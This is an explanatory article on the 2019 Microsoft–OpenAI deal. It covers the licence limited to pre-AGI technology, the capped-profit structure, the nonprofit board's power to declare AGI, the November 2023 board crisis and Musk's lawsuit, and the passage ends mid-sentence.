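# The 2019 Microsoft–OpenAI deal: a licence limited to pre-AGI technology and a board that decides what counts as AGI

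## Why OpenAI and Microsoft made a deal in 2019

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, a San Francisco artificial intelligence laboratory then known mainly for research on game-playing and text generation. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing and its preferred partner for commercializing its technology. Under an unusual provision, Microsoft's commercial rights covered only "pre-AGI" technology, meaning whatever OpenAI built before it reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. The companies rewrote these terms several times as OpenAI grew and dropped the AGI provision in April 2026.

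Most of the evidence about why each side wanted the deal comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. The case made years of internal email public. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the documents, cautioned that the batch released in January 2026 was a partial record selected by Musk's side to support his claims.

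### The nonprofit and its Charter

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case, described their reasons in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The founders believed that someone other than Google should develop AGI, and they wanted a foundation to own the technology and use it for the good of the world. They stated in the founding papers that OpenAI would not exist for anyone's private gain.

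OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This is an economic test, based on the work people are paid to do rather than on consciousness or a score in any particular exam. The 2019 contract with Microsoft used nearly the same words, according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*.

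### Why donations were not enough

When OpenAI was founded, it announced that donors had committed $1 billion, but it received much less. In a court motion, OpenAI (2025) cited its tax filings and put its charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020 at about $133.2 million. Roughly $38 million of that came from Musk.

Meanwhile, the research was getting more expensive. In 2017 OpenAI was training systems to play Dota 2, a competitive video game, and found that it needed far more computing power than it had expected. According to a timeline OpenAI later published, it realized early that year that AGI would take billions of dollars of computing. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough. Five years of donations to OpenAI would have covered a little over 1% of $10 billion. OpenAI also had to pay researchers very high salaries and buy server time that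 corporate rivals with their own clouds could get below market rates.

The founders spent much of 2017 arguing over what to do. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever leaned towards a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. They did not agree, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

OpenAI could also have sold a product. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, considered this in a January 2018 email that appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. He thought becoming a for-profit could bring in revenue and investment, but that building a product from scratch "would steal focus". Brockman made much the same argument when he announced the Microsoft deal eighteen months later. He wrote for OpenAI (2019) that computing needed a lot of capital and that the obvious way to cover the cost was to build a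 product, "but that would mean changing our focus." OpenAI would license some of its pre-AGI technologies instead.

OpenAI seems to have reasoned that a licensee would handle customers, sales and support, while the lab handed over a model and went back to research. That division of labor is plausible, but it depends on the licensee being willing to wait. Musk's lawyers contend that Microsoft was not. In a filing that Alex Heath quotes in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, they wrote that Microsoft's board had approved $2 billion and that the company put in only half, hoping a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". This is an adversary's reading of Microsoft's documents, but if it is right, Microsoft wanted to cause some of the shift in focus that OpenAI hoped to avoid by licensing.

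### Capped profit and the 2018 term sheet

On 31 August 2018, Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP, the new for-profit partnership that would take Microsoft's money in 2019. Investors were to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". Musk conceded at trial that he had not read all of the term sheet, which was apparently four pages long (The Verge's *Did Musk even read the OpenAI term sheet?*).

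The term sheet shows that OpenAI meant to limit its investors almost a year before Microsoft became one. OpenAI may still have had Microsoft in mind when it drew up the limits, because Altman had told Microsoft in March 2018 about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He could not imagine that they had paid for an open research effort so that its leaders could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back."

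OpenAI announced its new limited partnership, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. The nonprofit's board would control it, and its mission would come ahead of returns to investors. OpenAI called the arrangement "capped profit" because those returns had a limit. For the first round of investors, who included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman's foundation, the limit was 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property into the partnership.

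It is doubtful that the cap constrained anyone much. OpenAI's corporate witness put the partnership's overall cap "north of $250 billion", a sum investors would have to receive before the nonprofit shared in the residual returns. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told colleagues on 14 July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". But in March Altman had written to Musk that investors understood they "should never expect a profit." The two descriptions can both be true, since a very risky investment can also have a very high maximum return.

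### Why Microsoft changed its mind

OpenAI became a Microsoft customer in 2016, when Microsoft offered it discounted computing on Azure, its cloud platform, and won it over from Amazon. In August 2017 Altman asked for a large expansion to support the Dota work, "probably something like $300 million at Azure list prices", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, replied that the deal would make sense only if it brought in more than $500 million of extra revenue. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

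Microsoft's doubts went beyond price. In an email thread that ran into January 2018, Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable processors. Harry Shum, Microsoft's head of AI research, said he had visited OpenAI the previous year and seen no sign of an "immediate breakthrough in AGI." Scott's main worry about refusing was bad publicity, since OpenAI might move to Amazon and criticize Azure as it left. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) emphasizes this wish to keep OpenAI away from Amazon. But Scott was not sure that goodwill alone was worth the price, and the thread ended a year and a half before Microsoft invested, so it is better evidence of why Microsoft hesitated than of why it eventually invested.

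Google's lead in AI appears to have been the larger reason. On 12 June 2019 Scott emailed Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Bill Gates, its co-founder, about OpenAI (Scott (2019), in *Thoughts on OpenAI*). Scott had dismissed the AI laboratories while they competed over games, but he changed his mind when they applied the same infrastructure to language. Google had built BERT, a language model whose large version has 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Microsoft took about six months to train its own version, even with the published design to copy, because its infrastructure was inadequate. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft started, so it had gained about a year to put the model into products and move on to bigger ones. Scott could see the results in Google Search, where one question-answering measure that Microsoft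 tracked had just risen by 10 percentage points. He concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

Nadella forwarded the email to Hood the same day, with a note that it explained "why I want us to do this". The email is unusually good evidence because it predates the deal and first came out in the antitrust case against Google, so Musk's lawyers did not pick it. But it is heavily redacted, and the legible parts are much more about Google and about Microsoft's own weaknesses than about anything OpenAI had achieved.

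Scott and Hood then asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment. In a June 2019 memo, according to GeekWire's coverage of Scott's testimony, they argued that building an equivalent program without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky" because Microsoft lacked experience and talent. They also argued that Azure needed what Scott called a "frontier AI workload", a customer whose demands would force the platform to improve. Hood noted in July that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure revenue than from any capped return on its shareholding.

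Gates disagreed and wanted Microsoft to build its own AI. Nadella testified that he and Scott prevailed, having concluded that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. At the 2026 trial he called the investment a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and he described OpenAI as a laboratory no one else was willing to fund (GeekWire). Khosla and Hoffman had already invested in OpenAI, though much less, so his claim about funding is too strong.

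### The terms of July 2019

According to Gonzalez Rogers's order, Microsoft would pay $1 billion for a convertible limited partnership interest in OpenAI LP, with rights to up to $20 billion of its profits. This cap was 20 times the investment, compared with 100 times for the first investors. The filing quoted in Heath's article also gives a multiple of 20, though the heading above it puts the cap at $500 billion. That was a figure for total returns that Altman and Scott had discussed in November 2018.

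The public did not learn the number at the time. OpenAI declined to disclose it to Fortune (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*), and Musk's lawyers say Microsoft had asked to keep it out of the announcement.

Under a second contract, the Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement (JDCA), Microsoft would build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and would be the only cloud supplier to both the nonprofit and the partnership. Microsoft also received a commercial licence, which in 2019 covered one model for one year. In the joint press release, Microsoft (2019) said the two companies would jointly build new Azure supercomputing technologies and OpenAI would move its services to Azure. Kahn pointed out that some of the $1 billion would presumably return to Microsoft as payment for cloud services.

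Microsoft also gained some power over the partnership. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the exhibits, lists "Major Decisions", including mergers, dissolution and changes to the company's structure, that needed the limited partners' consent. The partners voted in proportion to their contributions, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so the nonprofit's board controlled the partnership but could not restructure it without Microsoft's agreement. If the 85% counts Microsoft's full $1 billion, the other limited partners had contributed less than $180 million between them. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft's stake was "significant but not majority", which is compatible with the 85% because others besides the limited partners held interests in OpenAI LP.

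The exact day of signing is uncertain. The companies announced the deal on 22 July. Gonzalez Rogers gave only the month of signing. The date of 2 July comes from Ithildin's *Sam Altman*, a secondary dossier that cites the order and the parties' pretrial statement.

### Why an exception for AGI suited both companies

The AGI exception gave OpenAI an answer to the objection that taking $1 billion from one of the largest companies in the world conflicted with its promise to develop AGI for everyone. OpenAI could say that it was selling intermediate products and keeping AGI itself. Brockman told Kahn that there was no contradiction, because licensing would pay for the work on AGI and OpenAI would refuse any licence that went against its mission.

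The profit cap could not have done this alone, because it limited only what Microsoft could take out of OpenAI LP as an investor. It did not limit what Microsoft might earn from using OpenAI's technology in its own products or from Azure, where Hood expected to make most of the money. If the licence had covered AGI, Microsoft could have made enormous profits without reaching the $20 billion limit.

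It is harder to establish why Microsoft accepted the exception. It may have thought it was giving up rights only to something far off. This is an inference, and the closest thing to direct evidence is Shum's remark about seeing no immediate breakthrough, which described a visit more than two years before the deal. The reasons Scott and Hood gave in 2019 support it less directly, since catching up with Google, learning to train large models and finding a demanding customer for Azure would all have been useful even if AGI never arrived. But Nadella and Scott had become much more optimistic about OpenAI's research by the time of the deal, and they may have taken AGI seriously and still accepted the limit because OpenAI would not license its technology without one.

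## What Microsoft's licence covered and what it left out

OpenAI publicly described the licence in one sentence of its July 2019 announcement, limiting it to "some of our pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI would develop a technology on Microsoft's computers and then decide whether to license it. If it did, Microsoft could build the technology into products and sell them, but a system that met the definition of AGI would stay with OpenAI.

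OpenAI's freedom to withhold its technology may have protected it more than the AGI limit did. Brockman told Kahn, who covered the deal for Fortune, that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its technology. If that describes the contract accurately, OpenAI could have kept AGI from Microsoft by declining to license it. An AGI limit matters only if OpenAI has promised its future technology in advance, and in 2019 it had promised very little, since the licence covered one model for one year.

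The limit mattered much more once Microsoft had long-term rights to whatever OpenAI built. By the time the companies were renegotiating in 2025, Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030. *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati) reports that "the only risk" to that access was a decision by OpenAI's board about how capable its AI had become.

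The pre-AGI limit meant Microsoft could not demand AGI under the existing contract, but OpenAI could still sell it to Microsoft under a new one.

Neither company explained what "preferred partner" meant. The phrase normally suggests that the partner gets the first offer or the best terms, but the seller can still deal with others. OpenAI probably chose "preferred" with some care, because its announcement also called Microsoft its "exclusive" cloud provider.

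### What the public heard in July 2019

The joint press release that Microsoft published on the same day did not state the AGI limit. It named Microsoft as OpenAI's preferred partner for commercializing "new AI technologies", with no mention of "pre-AGI". The release mentions AGI repeatedly, always as something the partnership would help to create. One sentence lists "new AI technologies" and "the promise of artificial general intelligence" separately, from which a careful reader might have concluded that Microsoft would sell only the former. But most people who saw only the release had no reason to suspect a limit and could reasonably have thought that Microsoft would be selling AGI.

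News coverage could leave the same impression. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2019) reported that the partnership "will focus on Artificial General Intelligence". It noted that fear of AGI had led Musk to help found OpenAI, and it presented the announcement as a response to such concerns, quoting Altman's statement that AGI must be deployed safely and its economic benefits widely shared. A contract that withheld AGI from Microsoft would have addressed those concerns more concretely, but Altman did not mention one in the release.

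OpenAI's announcement was clearer about the limit, but it defined AGI differently from the contract. Brockman wrote that an AGI would master a field of study "to the world-expert level" and would master more fields than any one human. The contract instead used the Charter's test of paid work. Suppose an AI became a world expert in twenty sciences but could not do most paid jobs, many of which involve physical work or dealing with people. It would be AGI by Brockman's description but pre-AGI technology under the contract, so OpenAI could still license it to Microsoft.

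### What is known of the contract's text

The contract became public in early May 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. Hayden Field reported its release in The Verge's live trial coverage (Lopatto and Field, 2026), which quoted only the definition of AGI from the 36-page agreement. The contract uses the Charter's definition but makes it singular, referring to "a highly autonomous system".

Most of the licence's terms remain unconfirmed. The definition does not show which technologies OpenAI had to offer, whether Microsoft could renew after the first year, or whether OpenAI could license the same model to anyone else. It also does not show on what grounds either company could end the agreement, or how the arrival of AGI would affect technology Microsoft had already licensed.

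Nadella testified at the trial that the initial agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California. He also described an "exclusive" licence under which OpenAI kept the right to commercialize its own technology. But he was summarizing three deals, from 2019, 2021 and 2023, and the exclusivity may have come only with a later one.

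Reports of the trial differ on when Microsoft gained rights that extended to AGI. Piedmont Exedra attributes them to the 2025 restructuring, while Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, attributes them to the 2023 agreement. Both dates are later than 2019, which supports the view that the original contract left AGI out.

### A limit on scope or a right to terminate

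A contract can exclude AGI through a limit on scope, which defines what the licensee gets, or through a right to terminate, which lets the licensor take back something the licensee already has. For example, if a lease covers a house but not the garage, the tenant keeps the house whatever the landlord does with the garage. If the lease instead lets the landlord end it after finishing a new garage, the tenant can lose the house as well.

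Under a limit on scope, Microsoft would never have had a right to an AGI system, but it would have kept the older models until their licences ran out. A right to terminate would have let OpenAI withdraw the older models too. A contract might also make the whole licence expire automatically at AGI, and Microsoft would then lose the older models without OpenAI having to do anything.

The evidence from 2019 favours reading the AGI limit as a restriction on which technology the licence covered, not on how long it lasted. OpenAI's phrase was "pre-AGI technologies", which describes the technology and not the licence period. OpenAI's later public statement that Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI also fits this reading. The trial report is ambiguous, because having no interest in OpenAI's technology "after AGI" could mean having no right to technology developed after that point, or having no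 right to any of OpenAI's technology from then on.

Descriptions of the later agreements suggest more strongly that Microsoft's rights would end at AGI. Holmes and colleagues wrote that OpenAI could "cut off access". In October 2025 OpenAI described Microsoft's exclusive rights as lasting "until" AGI. Simon Willison, a programmer who traced the AGI wording on OpenAI's website from 2019 to 2026, took the clause to mean that AGI would void Microsoft's commercial rights (Willison 2026).

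The companies may have changed the clause between 2019 and 2025, or people may have described a limit on scope loosely. The two kinds of clause are easy to confuse when a licence covers all future models. Once OpenAI had built one AGI, its later flagship models would presumably be AGI too, so Microsoft would receive nothing new of importance under either clause.

A limit on scope and a right to terminate would have had different effects on Microsoft's use of older models. By 2025 Microsoft had built Copilot, its family of AI assistants, on OpenAI's technology. Under a limit on scope, Copilot could have kept running on pre-AGI models, but it would have gradually lost customers as better systems appeared elsewhere. A right to terminate might have forced Microsoft to replace the models at once. In 2019 Microsoft had no such product to lose. On the available evidence, the 2019 contract most likely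 contained a limit on scope, but the definition of AGI cannot confirm this by itself, and the contract could also have contained a right to terminate.

### The GPT-3 licence of September 2020

In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had introduced earlier that year. Customers used GPT-3 through an API, a service that takes in text over the internet and sends back the model's output. The next month, Altman explained the arrangement to Musk in a text message that The Verge lists among the trial exhibits: "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products." OpenAI could still release its work itself and would continue to offer API access to everyone.

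A copy of GPT-3 is worth considerably more than access through an API. An API customer depends on OpenAI to run the model and cannot look inside it. With its own copy, Microsoft could presumably run GPT-3 on its own servers and adapt it to its software. "Exclusive" seems to have meant that no other outside company would get the same rights, as OpenAI itself was also selling the use of GPT-3. Lawyers sometimes call this a sole licence, to distinguish it from one that shuts out even the owner.

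In a public response to a post about the licence, Musk wrote that it seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft." Altman was replying to this criticism in his text. Besides describing what OpenAI had kept, he argued that it could not compete with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft still seemed the best way to get the money "with the least compromise". Musk was not persuaded. He told Altman that it was unwise to be hypocritical, or even to appear so, and that OpenAI should "at least change the name".

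Altman could partly answer the complaint about openness, because the public could still use GPT-3. His answer to the complaint about capture was weaker. If OpenAI needed billions of dollars and Microsoft was the best source, OpenAI's legal right to refuse a licence was worth less than Brockman had suggested in 2019. Later in October, Altman asked Musk for advice about another Microsoft investment. While negotiating that investment in February 2021, he told Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet", according to emails that GeekWire reviewed.

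Notes from an October 2020 meeting record Microsoft executives' concern about a perception that the company was "effectively owning" OpenAI, and Nadella said they should give some thought to Musk's view. Questioned by Microsoft's lawyer at the 2026 trial, Nadella said Musk had never contacted him to object to the GPT-3 licence (GeekWire). That is consistent with the earlier record, since Musk had complained on social media and to Altman. The exclusive licence later became part of Musk's lawsuit.

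Nobody in these exchanges invoked the AGI limit. GPT-3 could write fluent text, but it was far from outperforming people at most paid work, so it was clearly pre-AGI technology. The episode is better evidence of how OpenAI used its choice over licensing. It is unclear whether GPT-3 was the one model promised in 2019 or the subject of a new agreement. Microsoft's lawyer listed it at trial as a separate milestone, which suggests a new agreement but does not prove one.

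### When licensed technology helps to build AGI

OpenAI could build on a model it had licensed to Microsoft to train a successor that met the definition of AGI. It might start from the older model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), reuse the code that trained the older model, or have that model write training material for the new one. In each case, technology licensed to Microsoft would have contributed to a system that Microsoft had no right to.

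OpenAI considered scaling up existing methods a likely route to AGI. In the 2019 announcement, Brockman listed advances from computer vision in 2012 to writing text in 2019, and attributed them all to applying deep neural networks (layered programs that learn from data) with increasing amounts of computing power. OpenAI and Microsoft would now build a platform that "will scale to AGI". If he was right, AGI might turn out to be a much larger system of the same kind as one Microsoft already had.

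The contract's definition settles part of the problem because it applies to a "system". The successor would be AGI no matter how much of it came from earlier work. The older model would not become AGI just because OpenAI had built on it, since it would be no better at people's jobs than before. If the limit is on scope, Microsoft would have no right to the successor but would keep the older model for as long as its licence lasted.

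Other clauses could change that result. Technology licences often give the licensee rights to improved versions of the licensed technology. If Microsoft's licence did so, an AGI trained from GPT-3's weights might count as both an improved version of GPT-3 and excluded technology. A well-drafted contract would specify which rule takes precedence, but the published accounts don't show whether the 2019 contract did.

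Training methods are harder to classify than models. The definition of AGI covers systems that outperform people at work, so it gives no direct way to tell a pre-AGI method from an AGI method. The same code might produce an ordinary model when run on a thousand processors and AGI when run on a million. If Microsoft had a right to the code, it could have had much of the method for building AGI but no right to the AGI that OpenAI built with it.

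Microsoft did receive some knowledge of this kind. Nadella testified that it obtained OpenAI's "know-how" over the three deals, though the trial report does not say how much of it came in 2019. Microsoft also gained the right to place 20 of its own employees at OpenAI, which Luciano-Adams dates to the 2023 agreement. OpenAI could ask for a model back, but it would have needed a separate promise from Microsoft not to use what those employees had learned. In October 2025 the companies wrote a separate rule for confidential research methods, so by then they evidently thought methods and models needed different treatment.

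Microsoft might also have tried to build AGI itself by training a licensed model further until it met the definition. The resulting system would contain OpenAI's technology, but Microsoft would have done the work that turned it into AGI. Altman's description of GPT-3 as a copy for Microsoft's "own products" does not settle who would control such a system. That would depend on whether Microsoft could modify the model, how it could use the modified version, and who owned the changes. If the licence was generous on these points, the AGI limit would have spared OpenAI from handing over an AGI it had built, but would have done little to stop Microsoft from using OpenAI's technology to build its own.

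A model might also turn out to be AGI after Microsoft had started selling it. If the limit depended only on what the model could do, Microsoft would have been selling something outside its licence without knowing it. Under a rule based on a decision by OpenAI's board, the licence would presumably have covered the model until the board acted. Microsoft would have had good reason to prefer that rule, since it could at least know on any given day whether its licence covered its products.

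## How the nonprofit board was to decide that AGI had been reached

OpenAI used to state on its website that "the board determines when we've attained AGI", meaning the board of the nonprofit. Once the directors decided that a system was AGI, Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover it. The directors had to decide by applying a twelve-word definition. OpenAI does not appear to have published any procedure for doing so, or, before October 2025, any way for Microsoft to contest the result.

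### How early the board had this power

The sentence comes from OpenAI's page *Our structure* and probably dates from June 2023. Gizmodo, writing when the board had six members, said OpenAI had published it "last June". Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (November 2023) repeated the rule. OpenAI has since removed the sentence. The current version of the page describes the company after its October 2025 restructuring and does not mention who determines AGI.

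It is less certain that the board had this power in 2019. OpenAI's announcement of the deal did not mention the board, and The Verge quoted only the definition of AGI from the contract. Holmes and colleagues, in The Information, report that the board's power was part of the original negotiation and that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about it, at a time when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. That supports the idea that Microsoft accepted the AGI exception because AGI seemed remote. But Holmes and colleagues were writing years later, after the companies had rewritten their agreement more than once, and may have mistakenly attributed a later term to the first deal.

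The board controlled OpenAI LP, so it could probably have settled OpenAI's position on AGI even if the contract did not mention the board. But the contract's wording would have mattered in a dispute. If it only defined AGI, Microsoft could have asked a court to decide whether a system met the definition. If it gave the decision to the board, Microsoft would probably have had to show that the directors had acted in bad faith or ignored the definition, which is much harder.

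### What the definition leaves open

The contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." In 2019, Brockman described AGI as a world expert in many fields. His description was more demanding in one way, because an AI only slightly better than ordinary workers at most jobs would meet the contract's definition but not his. In an April 2025 court pleading, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", which, taken literally, would include a chess program. Only the contract's wording would have counted against Microsoft, and almost every term in it is vague.

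"Highly autonomous" presumably means that the system can carry out a task without a person directing each step. It cannot mean that nobody supervises the system, because human employees have managers too. OpenAI's product design could also affect whether a system qualified. If OpenAI required a person to approve every action for safety reasons, a very capable system might never act autonomously, and the directors would have to decide whether to judge it by what it did or by what it could do.

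"Outperforms" could refer to quality, speed or cost, and the humans could be average workers or the best in their profession. Suppose an AI writes a contract slightly worse than a good lawyer would, but does it in a minute for a dollar. Many clients would choose the AI, though someone judging only the quality would prefer the lawyer's version. It is also unclear how to treat a system that is better on average but occasionally makes a disastrous mistake.

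"Most" presumably means more than half, but that could be of jobs, tasks, hours or wages. These measures can give different answers for a system that does desk work but no physical work. Suppose desk work takes up 45% of working hours and earns 60% of wages. An AI that outperforms people at all of it would be AGI if the board counted wages, but not if it counted hours. An AI that outperforms people at only 80% of desk work, by either measure, would cover 48% of wages and 36% of hours, so it would not be AGI on either count.

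"Economically valuable" work is presumably paid work, which would exclude unpaid care of children and relatives. But the value of work changes as AI improves. When an AI can translate for almost nothing, people spend less on translation, so it makes up a smaller share of the economy, and work that people still do better makes up a larger share. If the board measured value by current wages, the threshold for AGI could keep rising as AI took over more work. The board could avoid this by using a list of jobs from a fixed year, such as 2019, but the definition does not specify one.

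The word "system" is also ambiguous. If OpenAI built separate models for law, medicine and programming, any one of them might not outperform people at most work, but a product that combined them all behind one interface might.

### Testing the definition on actual systems

OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model much stronger than GPT-3, in March 2023. Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, argued that it was already AGI. His lawyers pointed out that it had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants. It also scored 77% on an exam for advanced sommeliers. They cited a paper by Microsoft's own researchers, who found GPT-4 "strikingly close to human-level performance" on tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields. The researchers thought one could reasonably view it as an "early (yet still incomplete)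 version" of AGI.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 was unusually general, but it does not show that GPT-4 met the contract's definition, so the board had good reasons not to call it AGI. Lawyers have to do much more than pass the bar exam, including getting the facts out of clients, negotiating, and managing a case for months. GPT-4 mostly answered one request at a time and relied on a person to decide what to ask next, so it was hardly "highly autonomous". Musk's lawyers claimed that it was superior to humans on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", but that could still be far less than most. The Microsoft researchers described it as "close to human-level", which also falls short of outperforming humans.

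The leading systems of late 2026 are much stronger candidates than GPT-4. They can carry out long software tasks with little supervision, so they do not fail as clearly on autonomy. The board's decision would depend largely on whether it counted physical work. If it did, these systems would probably still fall short, because so many jobs involve handling objects or looking after people in person. If it counted only work done at a computer, reasonable directors could disagree about whether the systems qualified.

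The definition is about how well a system performs, so the board could find that a system was AGI while unemployment was still low. Employment figures would not be enough to show whether a system met the definition. A company may keep its staff for years after an AI could do their jobs, because it has to reorganize, satisfy regulators or persuade customers. It may also blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway.

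### Why OpenAI would want its directors to decide

OpenAI's founders argued about who should control AGI well before the Microsoft deal. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to emails The Verge lists among the trial exhibits. Musk wanted control at first but said this would change quickly. He suggested a board of 12 people, or about 16 if the board really was going to decide the world's fate. He wanted every member to have a good knowledge of technology, at least a basic understanding of AI, and strong morals.

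The nonprofit's board was smaller than that, but its legal duties made it a reasonable choice. The 2018 term sheet for OpenAI LP warned investors that the directors' fiduciary duties, their legal obligations to act in another's interest, ran "exclusively to the Nonprofit". When OpenAI announced OpenAI LP in March 2019, it wrote that the partnership's own primary duty was to advance the aims of the Charter. In a later essay on its plans for AGI, OpenAI added that the nonprofit could "override any for-profit interests" and even cancel its equity obligations to shareholders if safety required it.

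Ordinary company directors who gave up a valuable commercial relationship would have to justify it to shareholders, but OpenAI's directors could declare AGI and cost Microsoft billions of dollars without breaching their duty. Microsoft could not have made the decision impartially, since it stood to lose the technology. Musk alleges in his complaint that the board's only fiduciary duty was "to humanity", which goes a little further than the term sheet. In practice, humanity cannot sue a director, and it is mainly state attorneys general who enforce a charity's purpose.

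A duty to the mission gives directors no test for recognizing AGI. OpenAI had a five-level scale for ranking its progress, which Fortune (2024) covered when the company was reportedly close to the second level. But Fortune suggested that OpenAI might be avoiding the term "AGI" when discussing the scale because the term had become so loaded, and that the company could still announce AGI suddenly. OpenAI could argue that any fixed test would go out of date, or that engineers would train models to pass it. This is a good reason to leave the directors some judgment, but a weaker reason to leave the public and Microsoft guessing whom the directors would consult, how they would vote, and whether they would have to give reasons.

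OpenAI also stood to gain commercially from declaring AGI, which would free its most valuable technology from Microsoft's licence and let OpenAI keep it or sell it on better terms. In a 2023 joke that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined the board paying investors their capped return and saying "bye", leaving them with "no legal recourse". Musk's lawyers worried about the opposite. They argued that the board would have "every reason to delay" a finding of AGI because OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers.

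The directors' duty to the mission, and the fact that some of them had no financial stake in OpenAI, gave some protection against a decision made for profit. But three of the six directors in 2023 (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked for the company, so the three outsiders needed at least one of them for a majority. The nonprofit also had a financial interest, since it would receive the profits above the investors' caps. After the 2025 restructuring it held 26% of the for-profit company, worth about $130 billion, and nearly all its directors also sat on that company's board. A director might sincerely believe that more money for OpenAI would help the mission, and so prefer the profitable answer without seeking personal gain.

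### November 2023

A board with the formal power to resist investors may still be unable to use it. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board. Lopatto and Field report that Brockman testified he learned of his removal in an eight-minute call and was given no reason. He resigned from the company soon afterwards. Nadella invited both men to lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft and offered other OpenAI employees jobs there at the same salary.

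Within five days Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever and two outside directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had agreed to leave the board that had dismissed him. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, an economist, joined him. Microsoft, which previously had no seat on the board, gained an observer.

Musk's lawyers blamed Microsoft's leverage. They said Microsoft had paid only a fraction of a promised $10 billion and could have crippled OpenAI by withholding computing power. They also alleged that a lawyer for OpenAI told Toner the directors could face claims from investors if the company failed, which she considered intimidation. Investors' claims would have been hard to reconcile with the warning in the 2018 term sheet, but directors might still have feared an expensive lawsuit.

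The complaint also alleged that Altman picked the new directors himself, with Microsoft's approval. Messages that came out later support part of this. According to Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*, Altman vetted candidates in a text thread with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, hours before OpenAI announced the new board. The thread shows that Microsoft had a say in who would join the board that could end its rights to OpenAI's best technology, but not that Microsoft chose the directors or asked them for any promise about AGI.

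In the board's defence, the dispute was about Altman, not AGI. Musk's lawyers alleged that a breakthrough towards AGI, linked to a project called Q*, was part of the reason he was dismissed, but they based this on press reports and their own belief, and the board did not mention a breakthrough in its statement. The new directors owed the nonprofit the same duty as the old ones. Musk's lawyers also objected that the new directors lacked expertise in AI, but an economist such as Summers may be at least as well placed as an AI researcher to judge what counts as "most economically valuable work".

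Still, the episode is fairly strong evidence against relying on the board alone. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but three of the four who used it lost their seats within a week. A decision that took AGI away from Microsoft would have threatened Microsoft's business more directly than a change of chief executive. The board might have been able to enforce such a decision with the support of Altman and the staff, who could have gained from better terms elsewhere. It probably could not have enforced it against their wishes, so in practice OpenAI's management would have had a large say in deciding when AGI had been reached.

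### Musk's attempt to have a court decide

In May 2023 Musk texted Altman that he was concerned Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". On 29 February 2024 he sued OpenAI in a California state court. He asked the court to declare that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence, and to rule the same for Q* and other models OpenAI was developing.

This argument had a weakness because Musk accepted in his complaint that the board determined, for the purposes of the licence, whether OpenAI had attained AGI. If so, GPT-4 remained within the licence until the board acted, however capable it was. Musk's lawyers answered that the new board was "captured, conflicted, and compliant" and would put the decision off forever, so the court should make it instead. But Musk was not a party to the licence and relied instead on what he called the "Founding Agreement", a promise by Altman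 and Brockman to develop AGI for humanity and not for a company's profit, which he pieced together from OpenAI's founding papers and emails.

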